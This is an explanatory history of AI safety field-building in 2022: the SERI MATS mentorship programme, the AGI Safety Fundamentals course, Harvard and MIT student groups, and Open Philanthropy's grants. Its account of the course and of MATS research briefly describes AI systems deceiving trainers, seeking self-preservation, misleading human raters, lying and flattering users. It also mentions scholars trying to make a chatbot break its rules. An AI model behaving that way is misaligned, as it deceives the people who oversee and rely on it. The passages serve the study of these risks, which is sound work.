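# AI safety field-building in 2022: SERI MATS, AGI Safety Fundamentals and university groups

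## Why did AI safety start training newcomers at scale in 2022, and who paid?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes technical research and governance, which covers the laws, standards and company policies for building and releasing these systems. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Field-building is work to increase the number or skill of the people in a field. Field-builders often talk about a talent pipeline, the sequence from first contact with a field, through study and supervised research, to a job or grant in it.

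In 2022 a few programmes began moving far more people through that pipeline than before. AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) was an online reading course on alignment. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Student groups formed at universities, including the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, paired newcomers with established researchers. AI Safety Camp (AISC) organised newcomers into small teams to work on part-time research projects.

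Many of the organisers and funders came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Its donors also support global health and farm animal welfare, but the members who cared most about AI were usually longtermists, who give great weight to how the far future turns out.

### A field of a few hundred people

The field was tiny, with about 400 full-time equivalents according to Hilton (2023), *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. That was up from his earlier estimate of 300. He counted only people working directly on existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. About three quarters of them did technical research. *New 80,000 Hours estimate*, a post of the same figures on the forum LessWrong,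 gives a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000 and adds a very uncertain 800 or so people in complementary roles.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the best figure for 2025, about 1,100 people working in AI safety, with 600 in technical work and 500 in everything else. The same author had estimated 400 for 2022, with 300 in technical work and 100 in everything else. The author listed organisations, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and then made what they call an intuitive guess.

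The field probably grew somewhat less than the counts suggest, which is a near tripling in three years. The same analysis fits growth rates of about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for the rest, which would have turned 300 and 100 people into roughly 530 and 220, or 750 in all. The technical figure is close to the new count, but the non-technical one is far below it. Some of the gap presumably comes from better counting, since the author told commenters that the newer list of technical organisations covers more of them than the old one did. The current count may still be too low. One commenter noticed that every revision had raised the historical numbers, and estimated from this that the true total could be 1.5 times the current count, or even double.

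Of the 70 technical organisations in the analysis, 23 began in 2021 or 2022, including the AI company Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Newcomers in 2022 therefore had noticeably more places to apply to than those in 2020.

### The case for training newcomers

*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), the call for applicants to the second cohort of SERI MATS, explains the reasoning behind the expansion. The organisers believed that many potential alignment researchers already existed, and that mundane obstacles held them back more than a lack of innate talent did. Some knew nobody in the field who could mentor them. Others had no peers to discuss research with, could not afford to go without a salary, or did not want to risk their careers on an unusual subject.

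The programme offered participants $6,000 for completing the initial training and a two-week trial with a mentor, and $16,000 at the end of the summer. It also covered housing and office space in Berkeley, California, where scholars would live and work near one another and the researchers they hoped to join.

The organisers offered very little evidence for the diagnosis, mainly their impression that shared housing and offices had gone well for the first cohort. But it can be tested. If it is right, people who receive a mentor and a stipend should go on to do useful research, and many of them should be people who would not have done so otherwise.

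The organisers thought their main constraint was mentor time, and said they would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. But if mentors are scarce, stipends and introductions mostly increase the number of people waiting for one. The solution is for trainees to become mentors, which the organisers listed among their aims. That takes years and makes the quality of the early cohorts very important.

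The main funder was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, on grants. In August 2022 two of its staff, Bergal and Zabel, explained why it had begun to pay the organisers of student groups. Open Philanthropy had surveyed people working on the projects it valued most and asked what had led them to that work. Of the credit respondents gave to EA-related sources, 6 to 7% went to local and student groups, and between two thirds and three quarters of that went to student groups.

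That works out at 4 or 5% of the credit. Zabel put more weight on how much groups differed, even among top universities. She inferred from this that a somewhat better organiser could produce a much better group. For example, she argued that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it if it increased the chance of getting a very strong group instead of a median one by five percentage points. This inference is weaker than the arithmetic, because universities differ in their students as well as their organisers. A survey of people who ended up in the field also cannot show how many of them would have got there anyway.

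Zabel also argued for student groups devoted to AI safety alone. Someone who started from the evidence that very powerful AI might be near would probably recruit by talking to the relevant people about AI, rather than by promoting a general philosophy of doing good. The philosophical route seemed natural to people in longtermist work because most of them had come in through EA's philosophical arguments. But many students would think human extinction was bad without hearing those arguments, and some who cared about AI risk would find little for them in a general EA group.

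Both writers worried that generous pay could attract organisers who did not share the goals, and that the results of organising are hard to measure. Bergal preferred truth-seeking organisers to ambitious ones, because an energetic organiser with a weak grasp of the subject could put off the students the field wanted. By then Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated directly.

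Zabel wrote of "the abundance of funding in the space right now" and of the potentially short time in which it had to be spent to do any good. If transformative AI is ten years away, a grant that produces a researcher in two years is worth much more than one that takes eight. Open Philanthropy had set out to roughly double its giving in 2022. It fell short, but it recommended more than $650 million across all its causes, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

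### Where Open Philanthropy's money went

Only a small part of that sum paid for training people in AI safety. The change in scale is clearest in SERI MATS. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the 2021 pilot, in grants that Good Ventures dates to November of that year. Over 2022 the programme received about $5.05 million, roughly 26 times as much.

The first 2022 funding supported the second cohort. Open Philanthropy then gave Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, a grant for office space and operations so that a cohort that had started in Berkeley could continue in London (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*). The third cohort drew on two awards totaling nearly $3.6 million, recorded by Good Ventures as *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* and *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*.

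The year's largest related grant, Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard Square Coworking Space*, was not specific to AI. It paid $8,875,000 for a five-year lease and refurbishment to provide desks for around 50 people at EA organisations. The table lists such general grants separately from those specifically for AI safety.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Scope | Grant record |
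|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERI MATS, second cohort | April 2022 | $1,008,127 | Seminar, workshops and mentored research | AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| SERI MATS, through Conjecture | October 2022 | $457,380 | London extension | AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| SERI MATS, third cohort, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | November 2022 | $2,047,268 | Seminar, workshops and mentored research | AI safety | Good Ventures |
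| SERI MATS, third cohort, through AI Safety Support | November 2022 | $1,538,000 | Same programme | AI safety | Good Ventures |
| Harvard AI Safety Office | 2022 | $250,000 | Temporary office for the Harvard AI Safety Team, one year | AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Safety Hub | September 2022 | $203,959 | Start-up costs and contractors | AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| BlueDot Impact | June 2022 | $2,009,000 | General support for a provider of online courses | Several causes | Good Ventures |
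| University Organizer Fellowship | 2022 to 2024 | about $5,873,322 | Pay and expenses for organisers of student groups | Several causes | Open Philanthropy |
| Century Fellowship, 2022 cohort | 2022 | $1,889,027 | Two years' support for people early in their careers | Several causes | Open Philanthropy |
| Harvard Square coworking space | August 2022 | $8,875,000 | Five-year lease and refurbishment | EA in general | Good Ventures |

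The rows for AI safety alone add up to about $5.5 million, more than nine tenths of it for SERI MATS. The rows below them also include money for other causes. Berger describes the grant to BlueDot Impact, the new organisation set up by the people behind AGISF, as money for courses related to several of Open Philanthropy's priority causes. The University Organizer Fellowship supported EA, longtermist and rationality groups as well as AI groups, at universities from Manila to Bergen, and its total covers three years. The sum of the whole table therefore overstates the money for AI safety training several times over.

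Open Philanthropy's own categories do not sort the grants cleanly either. It gave about $11,622 to help a new Oxford group, the OxAI Safety Hub, build an AI safety community, but filed the grant under growing the EA community. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a November grant of $5,160,000, as much as SERI MATS received all year, to an organisation that did both research and field-building. The table omits this grant because general support cannot be divided between research and training.

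The same few people were involved in several of these efforts, and they had one large funder, Open Philanthropy. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had co-founded the Stanford initiative that SERI MATS came from, was one of the eight Century Fellows of 2022. Open Philanthropy gave him a further $250,000 to travel between American universities, support their EA groups and pay organisers for their time. Another of the eight, Julia Karbing, used her fellowship to start the AI Safety Hub, which later received about $47,359 more from Open Philanthropy for a programme matching students with research mentors.

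### FTX, the pause and the higher bar

There were other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes mostly small grants, paid stipends to MATS scholars. The FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was newer and much richer. It began giving early in 2022 and stopped when the exchange went bankrupt that November.

The AI Safety Field Building Hub was one field-building project that depended on FTX's money. It opened in late July 2022 to interest established machine learning researchers in alignment and to mentor people who wanted to do similar outreach. Its founder, who had interviewed 97 researchers earlier in the year, describes the work in *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*. The hub published most of the interview transcripts with an analysis. It also piloted a survey in which researchers spent about five hours reading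 AI safety material and answering questions on it. Of the 28 who finished, eight came away clearly interested in alignment and two were annoyed by it. The founder wanted a better ratio before going further.

The hub closed after six months, as the FTX funding ran out. FTX's collapse was not the only reason. The founder said the hub had failed to mentor newcomers and the work had felt draining even before FTX's troubles began. The founder was also planning a narrower successor, if someone would fund it. The collapse removed the prospect of growing and left grantees wondering whether FTX's bankruptcy estate would demand its grants back.

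FTX's collapse also affected programmes that had never taken its money, because their own funder, Open Philanthropy, now had more applicants. Later in November, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments, including those for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, gave the reasons at the time and restated them in Karnofsky (2023), *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. With FTX gone, Open Philanthropy would be choosing among more projects and so would have to fund a smaller share of them. It also had less wealth to draw on because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. Open Philanthropy's spending and the longtermist community had both been growing, and it expected that growth to continue.

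The shares fell sharply, and Berger reports that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value over 2022. This was their fastest decline, even as Open Philanthropy gave away more than in any previous year.

During the pause, Open Philanthropy could still make small, urgent grants that seemed sure to clear any future bar. The two awards for the third MATS cohort are dated that same November, so Open Philanthropy had either already committed to them or counted them as exceptions. To set the new bar, its staff ranked nearly every longtermist grant of the previous 18 months, along with some FTX-associated grants, using rough estimates of impact and their own intuition. They also worked out what Open Philanthropy could afford to spend each year over the next 20 to 50 years. The pause ended after a month or two, around the turn of the year, and grantmaking resumed with a higher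 bar. Open Philanthropy also took applications through a separate programme for people left without funding by FTX's collapse.

The higher bar did not mean a smaller total, as Berger expected more than $700 million of grants in 2023 across all causes. But funding for a single organisation could still fall sharply. BlueDot's next grant, in June 2023, was £300,000, or about $388,890 according to Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*. That was a fifth of what it had received a year earlier, though the two grants may have been meant to last for different lengths of time. The caution had eased by June 2025, when Open Philanthropy recommended $25,649,888 to BlueDot over three years, according to Good Ventures. That is about $8.5 million a year for one training organisation, compared with $5.5 million for all the 2022 grants specifically for AI safety in the table above.

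## How did the online course and the university groups bring people in?

### The reading course

AGISF grew out of a struggling reading group in Cambridge, England. Newcomers came to discuss a technical paper, couldn't follow it and didn't return, while the regulars kept having to explain the same basics. There was no introductory course, and the usual advice to beginners was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to find a researcher willing to talk.

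Late in 2020 Richard Ngo, a PhD student at Cambridge who later joined OpenAI, offered to arrange the best readings into a course. EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, tried the course early in 2021 with ten people who led AI safety groups elsewhere, then opened it to online applicants that summer.

A participant in 2022 joined a group of four to six people with similar knowledge of machine learning. Each week they did two to two and a half hours of reading, then met a facilitator on a video call for an hour and a half. Facilitators could take a stipend of about $1,000. Most were not established researchers. Of the 28 who led groups in summer 2021, only four had machine learning experience at PhD or professional level.

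Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* devoted roughly the first half of the course to why advanced AI might be dangerous and the second half to possible technical solutions. In the version used in late 2022, an optional week 0 taught the basics of machine learning. Week 1 covered what AGI is and why machine learning might produce it. In one reading, the AI pioneer Rich Sutton set out his "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit more computing power have been the most effective in the end. Another summarised a forecast, based on the computing needed, which suggested that training a network as large as a human brain would probably be feasible within four decades.

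Week 2 covered how such a system might end up pursuing the wrong goals. Its designers might reward the wrong thing, so that it learned to score well without doing what they wanted. Or they might reward the right thing and still get a system with a different goal, because pursuing that goal had also earned rewards during training. A chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal would give an AI reason to preserve itself and gather resources. In week 3 participants read about how this could end in catastrophe. The scenarios included an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and AI systems that deceive people during training.

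The course turned to solutions in week 4, starting with AI that learns from people. An AI that only imitates humans has little incentive to misbehave, but it is hard to exceed human ability through imitation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an AI learns to act in ways that people rate highly, can go further, but it also rewards the AI for misleading the raters. Week 5 covered tasks too complex for a person to judge directly. Researchers had proposed splitting them into smaller tasks that people could check, or having two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Participants tried a simple version of the debate game themselves.

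Week 6 covered interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. Week 7 combined AI governance, career advice and agent foundations, which is research into mathematical theories of how AI systems relate to the world around them. Participants then had four weeks for a project of at least ten hours, such as training a small network or looking for unknown quirks in a language model. The earlier version, used from January to March 2022, had covered interpretability and agent foundations together in one week and governance in a separate week.

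Ngo wanted participants to disagree, so in his discussion prompts he asked how persuasive they found an argument and how the prediction of AGI might turn out to be false. But none of the core readings in the first three weeks argued that the danger was small, so the opposing case had to come from whoever was in the group. In 2021 a former participant complained that the week 2 readings simply assumed AGI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed and added part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that examined the question. By late 2022 that report had moved to the optional list.

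### How many people took it

Ngo reported about 150 participants and 25 facilitators in the summer 2021 round. The organisers later counted 168 participants, from roughly 260 applicants, and 28 facilitators. For the 2022 round, BlueDot Impact reports 450 applications and 342 offers. The course had doubled in size and made offers to about three quarters of applicants, up from two thirds. The 2022 round cost about £440 per student, or around £150,000 in total, a small sum compared with the grants to SERI MATS that year.

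The course cost little to run, but its quality suffered as a result. BlueDot describes the 2022 curriculum as a static list of resources with a few open-ended discussion prompts. The organisers did not know who was doing the reading or coming to the sessions, because facilitators mostly ignored the attendance form. The figure of 342 is therefore the number of people invited, and nobody can say exactly how many finished. The organisers also had too few facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people they knew, which limited the course's growth. Two staff members spent two weeks evaluating applications, and one then worked full time for three months on logistics.

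The 2021 round is better documented. About 71% of participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Of the 83 who filled in the final survey, 42% had become more worried about AI, 49% had not changed their minds and 5% were less worried. On average, they said they were 10% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. Those who answered were probably keener than those who did not, so the average effect across all participants may have been smaller. Most people who took the course had already read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety, so it seems to have organised existing interest more than it created new interest.

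The alignment course spent only about a week on policy, so the organisers built a separate governance track for 2022. The announcement, *AI Governance Course*, describes an 11-week online programme of readings, discussions, talks and a final project. Its author argued that no introduction to the subject was both thorough and able to take large numbers of newcomers. Ngo's *Alignment 201 curriculum* (2022) was a harder sequel for people who had finished the alignment course and taken courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning, but he advised most would-be researchers to get much more practical experience before reading all of it.

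By then the organisers had left EA Cambridge. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* says the new organisation was founded in August 2022, and its founding announcement says the team wanted to work only on courses. BlueDot Impact aimed the next alignment round, in February 2023, mainly at software engineers and students of technical subjects, but expected a quarter to a half of participants to come from other backgrounds.

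### Copying the course on campus

Student groups could reuse nearly all of the online course. Ngo's readings were free online, EA Cambridge shared its guides for organisers and facilitators, and hundreds of past participants were potential discussion leaders. A group still had to write an application form, email the computer science students and sort applicants into discussion groups. A student without time for that could advertise the online course instead, which might take a couple of hours.

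The EA group at Georgia Tech was less than a year old when it ran the course for 33 people in spring 2022. It advertised the course through university mailing lists, emphasised the cutting-edge research and offered a free book to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. About 30 of the participants were new to the group. The organisers said about 15 came out planning to work in AI safety, though students can easily change such plans.

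One organiser counted 16 university groups with significant AI safety activity in mid-2022 and about 30 by November. The count includes EA groups that ran an AI safety reading group among other things, so there were fewer dedicated AI safety groups. A former leader of Stanford's EA group who later helped set up MAIA came to think that dedicated groups generally did more good, especially at universities (*AI safety field building vs EA CB*). That fits Zabel's case for such groups.

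### Harvard and MIT

HAIST began in spring 2022, after Harvard students had spent a semester handing out books and running reading groups on existential risk. Its founder, Xander Davies, invited people he knew were interested, and nearly all of them joined. They met weekly for dinner and spent about half of each two-hour meeting silently reading a paper.

In autumn 2022, about 15 students from Harvard and MIT built two large AI safety organisations within three months. According to the organisers' review, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, their introductory programme, adapted from AGI Safety Fundamentals, drew over 230 applicants. About 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote the review near the end of term.

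The organisers gave much of the credit to how they recruited. They advertised on the mailing lists and course sites of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked well-connected students in those classes to message their friends. They presented alignment first as an unusually interesting technical problem and only then as an important one, which appealed to students who would never have joined a group about doing good. An organiser at the University of Southern California said that students there had also preferred the technical material, but that a good share of members remained unconvinced that AGI threatened humanity this century. Students who join for the technical problems may well remain interested mainly in those problems, and the skills they learn are also useful for making AI more powerful.

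Teaching was the other strength they named. All but one facilitator had done research on their group's subject, and most were PhD students. If a reading went badly in the groups that met early in the week, the organisers replaced it for the later groups. They also extended Ngo's seven-week curriculum to ten weeks, with two-hour meetings, so that participants could do all the reading during the meetings. They thought this helped people understand more and have better discussions.

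Open Philanthropy paid for HAIST's office near campus, where newcomers could meet members working on research. The two groups also held retreats for 85 people in total, with guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy. Several participants at each retreat said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field.

Over a dozen organisers each spent more than ten hours a week on the groups, and several worked on them more or less full time. Ngo's reading list was easy to copy, but few universities had that many willing organisers or PhD students who already did alignment research. When the Southern California organiser asked how to run a research programme without such people, one of the Harvard and MIT organisers advised against it, saying that poorly mentored projects could frustrate students and put them off the subject,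 and that practical training in machine learning was almost as valuable and much easier to do well.

The review also acknowledges that more people dropped out at MIT than at Harvard, and the organisers were not sure why. MAIA had no office and met in classrooms all over campus. It had also started later in the term, and fewer of its participants had joined with friends. The organisers wondered, too, whether MIT students disliked reading groups. Nobody could tell how much the office mattered, because the two campuses differed in so many other ways.

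Another mistake was putting so much effort into beginners. The groups had planned to spend more time on machine learning skills and research, but the introductory programme took priority when so many good applicants appeared. Experienced members had little to do, especially at MIT. A scheme that paired 20 students with research mentors did not start until late October, and most of the students did little research that term. One organiser had told students that some of the projects were probably useless for alignment and were meant to teach research skills.

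Many participants named interpretability as their favourite topic, but it came in weeks seven and eight, when many others had already left. Ngo had placed it in week six, and stretching the course to ten weeks pushed it back. The organisers planned to move technical material earlier. This was sensible to try, but the people who praised interpretability had all stayed long enough to reach it, and those who left in week three might have left anyway.

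The campus groups kept a little under half of those who enrolled, a smaller share than the online course kept in 2021, though the two figures measure slightly different things. The online participants had sought out a course on AI safety, whereas many at Harvard and MIT had answered an email, and recruiting more widely brings in more people who turn out not to be interested. By March 2023, according to The Harvard Crimson, HAIST had 35 members from the two universities and about 50 more students in its fellowship.

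### Stanford, and the critics

Stanford AI Alignment, which a student named Gabriel Mukobi announced in summer 2022, made a different pitch. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), an article in the Anchorage Daily News, tells the group's story. Mukobi's email to student mailing lists opened with two possible outcomes, a world without disease and poverty or human extinction. It didn't mention EA or longtermism, and it promised free bubble tea to anyone who came to the introduction. Stanford gave course credit for the group's seminar, and about 100 students had completed its discussion programmes by mid-2023.

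Mukobi had also written that the group would avoid approaching AI professors who did not share its concerns, because it feared damaging its reputation. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who taught a class on human extinction, thought the movement was cutting out academia. Students were learning from online forums where authors revised their posts in response to comments, which he did not consider a substitute for expert review. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, complained that talk of extinction had "hijacked" the conversation and distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. An Open Philanthropy spokesman answered that such harms also deserved a strong response, and that both problems stemmed from AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended.

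A more damaging criticism came in *University EA groups need fixing*, written by someone who had just resigned as president of Columbia's EA group. Three months after first getting involved, he flew to a conference in San Francisco and then to a retreat, where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem. He knew too little to argue, so he nodded and went home convinced. Other members rewarded him socially for his new opinion and never asked him to defend it, but they expected him to explain himself when he later changed his mind.

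He thought retreats had this effect because people in an unfamiliar place do not want to stand out, and have no time to look up counterarguments before the next conversation. He had since done something similar to others. At the end of an introductory course he led, two participants with no background in AI chose AI safety as the world's most pressing problem. He encouraged them to apply for conferences and workshops, but later thought he should have asked for their reasons instead. He also thought groups paid organisers far too much, and that the money had not made him take the job more seriously.

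This is one person's account of an EA group, and he admitted that he probably overestimated how much facilitators influence people. Those who become deeply involved may already have been inclined that way. A group with AI safety in its name is at least open about its conclusion, whereas an EA group invites students to work out for themselves which problem matters most. But HAIST and MAIA counted it as a success when students left a retreat more likely to choose an alignment career, and the Columbia organiser had also left his retreat more likely to choose one. Career intentions alone don't show whether a student weighed the arguments or went along with the group.

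*Bad omens in current community building* also describes weak answers to objections. It reports that a friend of the author took an introductory EA course that invited criticism in its first session. The organisers thanked him for his criticism but gave no satisfying reply, then built on the claims he had questioned.

Several people who replied to the Columbia post accepted much of it. One had felt the same pressure to hold particular beliefs, and pointed out that a group can count new AI safety researchers far more easily than people who have reached their own considered conclusions. This commenter wanted AI safety to have its own movement, separate from EA. Another objected that people who had reached AI safety through EA's principles should not have to leave EA, but was alarmed that organisers were using intense retreats to promote one cause. Staff who vet student organisers have said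 elsewhere that they put counterarguments to applicants in interviews. They most often turn a group down because its organisers agree with the ideas without understanding them, though they admit that some get through.

### Support for groups since 2025

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its funding programme for university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded the year before. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* describes the replacement, which covers a group's expenses and provides advice from an experienced organiser. Groups were to receive about as much money as before, usually through a payment card with a spending limit. Pathfinder also offers stipends to graduate students who organise groups. Open Philanthropy's fellowship had paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, according to the Anchorage Daily News.

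Pathfinder has since grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to fund all its programmes for two years. It is hiring a team for student groups and plans to fund regional organisers who would each look after several groups. Kairos used to worry that students would take too long to become useful if powerful AI arrived soon. It now estimates that its most promising participants start contributing within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once assumed, partly because some are dropping out of university to do so.

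The format from 2022 has also lasted. By October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism was directing groups to a version of the AGISF curriculum with all the reading done in the session, and MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) still assigns no work between meetings. The online course has grown much larger, and BlueDot Impact now says over 10,000 people have taken its courses.

Most American universities still have no AI safety group. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 in 2026. It blames a shortage of founders. The first organiser has to become "the AI safety person" on campus, often alone, and the students best suited to this tend to be busy. The initiative looks for capable students who have not thought of starting a group and offers to do some of the early organising for them. It will have to persuade them without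 lowering the standard for founders, because students who need persuading may not yet have thought hard about the arguments.

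## How did SERI MATS and AI Safety Camp train researchers?

A reading course taught newcomers the main arguments about AI alignment but gave them little practice at research. SERI MATS and AI Safety Camp offered that practice, but both were short of experienced researchers to supervise it. SERI MATS chose a small number of people and gave them regular time with an established researcher, while AI Safety Camp put newcomers into teams that largely supervised themselves.

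### From one mentor to seven

SERI MATS began in autumn 2021 with one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The trial lasted six weeks, according to Longterm Wiki's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, a copy of the organisers' post from that December. Hubinger picked some existing research, usually posts on the Alignment Forum, and each participant chose one piece to explain more clearly and extend. The organisers planned to publish the 10 to 15 results and invited readers to comment, but Hubinger decided who went on to original research. A mentor who knows the original well can quickly judge an explanation of it, but this is a weaker test of whether the participant can come up with new ideas.

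SERI MATS ran its first full-scale cohort in summer 2022. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* describes an application process with several stages, starting with questions from the mentors. The organisers asked each mentor for questions that would identify people the mentor would be happy to supervise, and applicants had to answer a separate set for each mentor they applied to. The organisers wanted applicants with technical research experience and about as much knowledge of alignment as the AGISF course provided. They extended the deadline to 22 May and still hoped to send decisions on 27 May.

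Successful applicants were to spend about ten hours a week for four weeks in June reading about and discussing one research agenda. They would then do a two-week "research sprint" in the first half of July with a mentor, who could see how they worked before committing to a whole summer. On 18 July, the Monday after the sprint was due to end, four posts linking to the programme's announcement appeared online. One explained Hubinger's own work, so the programme seems to have kept the exercise from the trial.

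Those who did well in the sprint would move to Berkeley for eight weeks, from 25 July to 16 September. Participants would receive the first $6,000 of the stipend even if they did not advance, so they could try research for a few weeks at little risk. The organisers were willing to keep funding promising scholars after the summer if their mentors agreed.

The programme ran much as announced. MATS, which has since dropped "SERI" from its name, reports 31 scholars and seven mentors, one more than the announcement had named. The mentors came from organisations including OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research groups. The online phase lasted five weeks instead of six.

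### Why the organisers protected mentors' time

The organisers thought that alignment research had no settled methods yet and that many different approaches might prove useful. They supported several at once to "decorrelate failure", so that if one approach failed, the others might still succeed. With seven mentors, the range of approaches was fairly narrow and depended on who was willing to take part.

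The organisers also believed that working one-to-one with a mentor was the quickest way to learn alignment research, and that many people would learn less from a reading list alone. They therefore preferred rejecting a strong applicant, who could try again in winter, to admitting a weak one, who would take up mentoring time that a better scholar could have used. They let mentors leave at any time and offered to change the programme's structure to suit them. In return for their time, mentors might get something like a research assistant, because the organisers generally wanted scholars to spend their first few months on the mentor's agenda rather than their own.

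This design is in tension with two of the organisers' other aims. They hoped scholars would eventually pursue original agendas, but a mentor's own questions probably favour people who already think like that mentor. They also wanted to reach talented people without contacts in the field, who would find it harder to guess what a particular mentor was looking for. To widen the pool for the next cohort, the organisers encouraged people who fell short of the listed criteria to apply, and said that several past scholars had not expected to get in.

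### More mentors and a support team

SERI MATS announced 17 mentors for its winter programme, including Neel Nanda, who worked on interpretability, and Vanessa Kosoy, who worked on mathematical theories of agents. People could also apply with their own research proposal, though the organisers warned that this route would probably be more selective.

MATS reports that this cohort had 58 scholars. The programme had almost doubled in size, and the number of scholars per mentor had fallen from about 4.4 to 3.4. Mentors were to spend one or two hours a week with scholars during the Berkeley phase, which ran full time from 3 January to 24 February 2023.

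The preceding online phase grew to six weeks, at 10 to 20 hours a week, and the timetable no longer had separate weeks for a sprint. The organisers also began to prefer applicants with postgraduate-level research experience and motivation "particularly on longtermist grounds".

In winter, SERI MATS also added a Scholar Support team. When it advertised the following cohort, SERI MATS explained that the team's staff held one-to-one check-ins, coached scholars on their research and helped them when they got stuck. This was partly a way to make the most of the mentors' limited hours. It may also have made it easier for scholars to ask for help. Mentors reviewed scholars for the extension after Berkeley, so scholars who were struggling had more reason to hide it from mentors than from support staff.

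Scholars also taught one another through study groups on interpretability, linear algebra and learning theory, and through short weekly talks. They once gathered in the office to try to get Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to break its rules. Staff organised workshops and seminars two or three times a week.

The organisers expected scholars to go on to jobs at alignment organisations, academic research, or independent work with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund. The online phase began on 7 November 2022, the month FTX collapsed.

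### What the scholars produced

MATS lists two pieces of work under the summer cohort. In one, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described "anomalous tokens", odd strings of text that made GPT models misbehave, sometimes by insulting Watkins. In the other, *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda tested whether different neural networks learn the same task in similar ways. Many interpretability researchers hope they do, because studying one network would then teach them something about others.

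The three trained small networks on a task from group theory, the branch of mathematics that covers operations like combining two rotations of a shape into one. They worked out an algorithm that a network could use for any finite group, and found that the networks consistently learned it. But the exact circuits, and the order in which they developed, varied arbitrarily between networks. The evidence for universality was therefore mixed, and researchers could not assume that the details of one network would carry over to another.

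The winter work was more practical. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, a team that included three scholars changed a model's behaviour without retraining it. They gave the model two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded its internal activity for each, and subtracted one from the other. Adding the difference to the model's activity as it wrote made the text more positive. One pair of prompts was enough, and the model did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

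MATS also lists *How to Catch an AI Liar*, which presents a lie detector that needs no access to a model's internals. After a suspected lie, the researchers asked the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and fed the answers into a simple statistical classifier. They trained the classifier only on answers from GPT-3.5, which they had told to lie about facts. It also worked on other models, including some trained to lie, and on lies told in a simulated sales job.

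Another group studied a network that had learned to solve mazes by heading for target squares. They found eleven internal channels that tracked where the goal was, and could partly control where the network went by changing them. They also found that the network had several goals, which depended on the context. This work bears directly on the worry about wrong goals from week 2 of the AGISF course.

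It is hard to judge how much credit the scholars deserve. Winter mentors co-wrote the steering, lie detection and maze papers, which fits the organisers' plan for scholars to start on a mentor's agenda. The most cited paper on the winter list, on the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, only one of whom MATS credits as a scholar. Citations to papers like that one are a poor measure of what the programme added.

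Scholars founded organisations too. Jesse Hoogland started Timaeus, which studies how a network's internal structure develops during training. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and works on interpretability. Apollo was soon working with the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*. Hobbhahn already had research experience when he joined SERI MATS. He was doing a PhD in Tübingen, had published safety research on the Alignment Forum, and received a nine-month stipend for independent work alongside his degree.

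AI Safety Camp can also claim some credit for Apollo. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp* (2023), its organisers counted six alumni at Apollo, including both co-founders. One Apollo researcher told them that the 2022 camp had brought him into the field and that his project from it still influenced Apollo's work. When people attend several programmes, each programme can count the same success.

### AI Safety Camp in 2022

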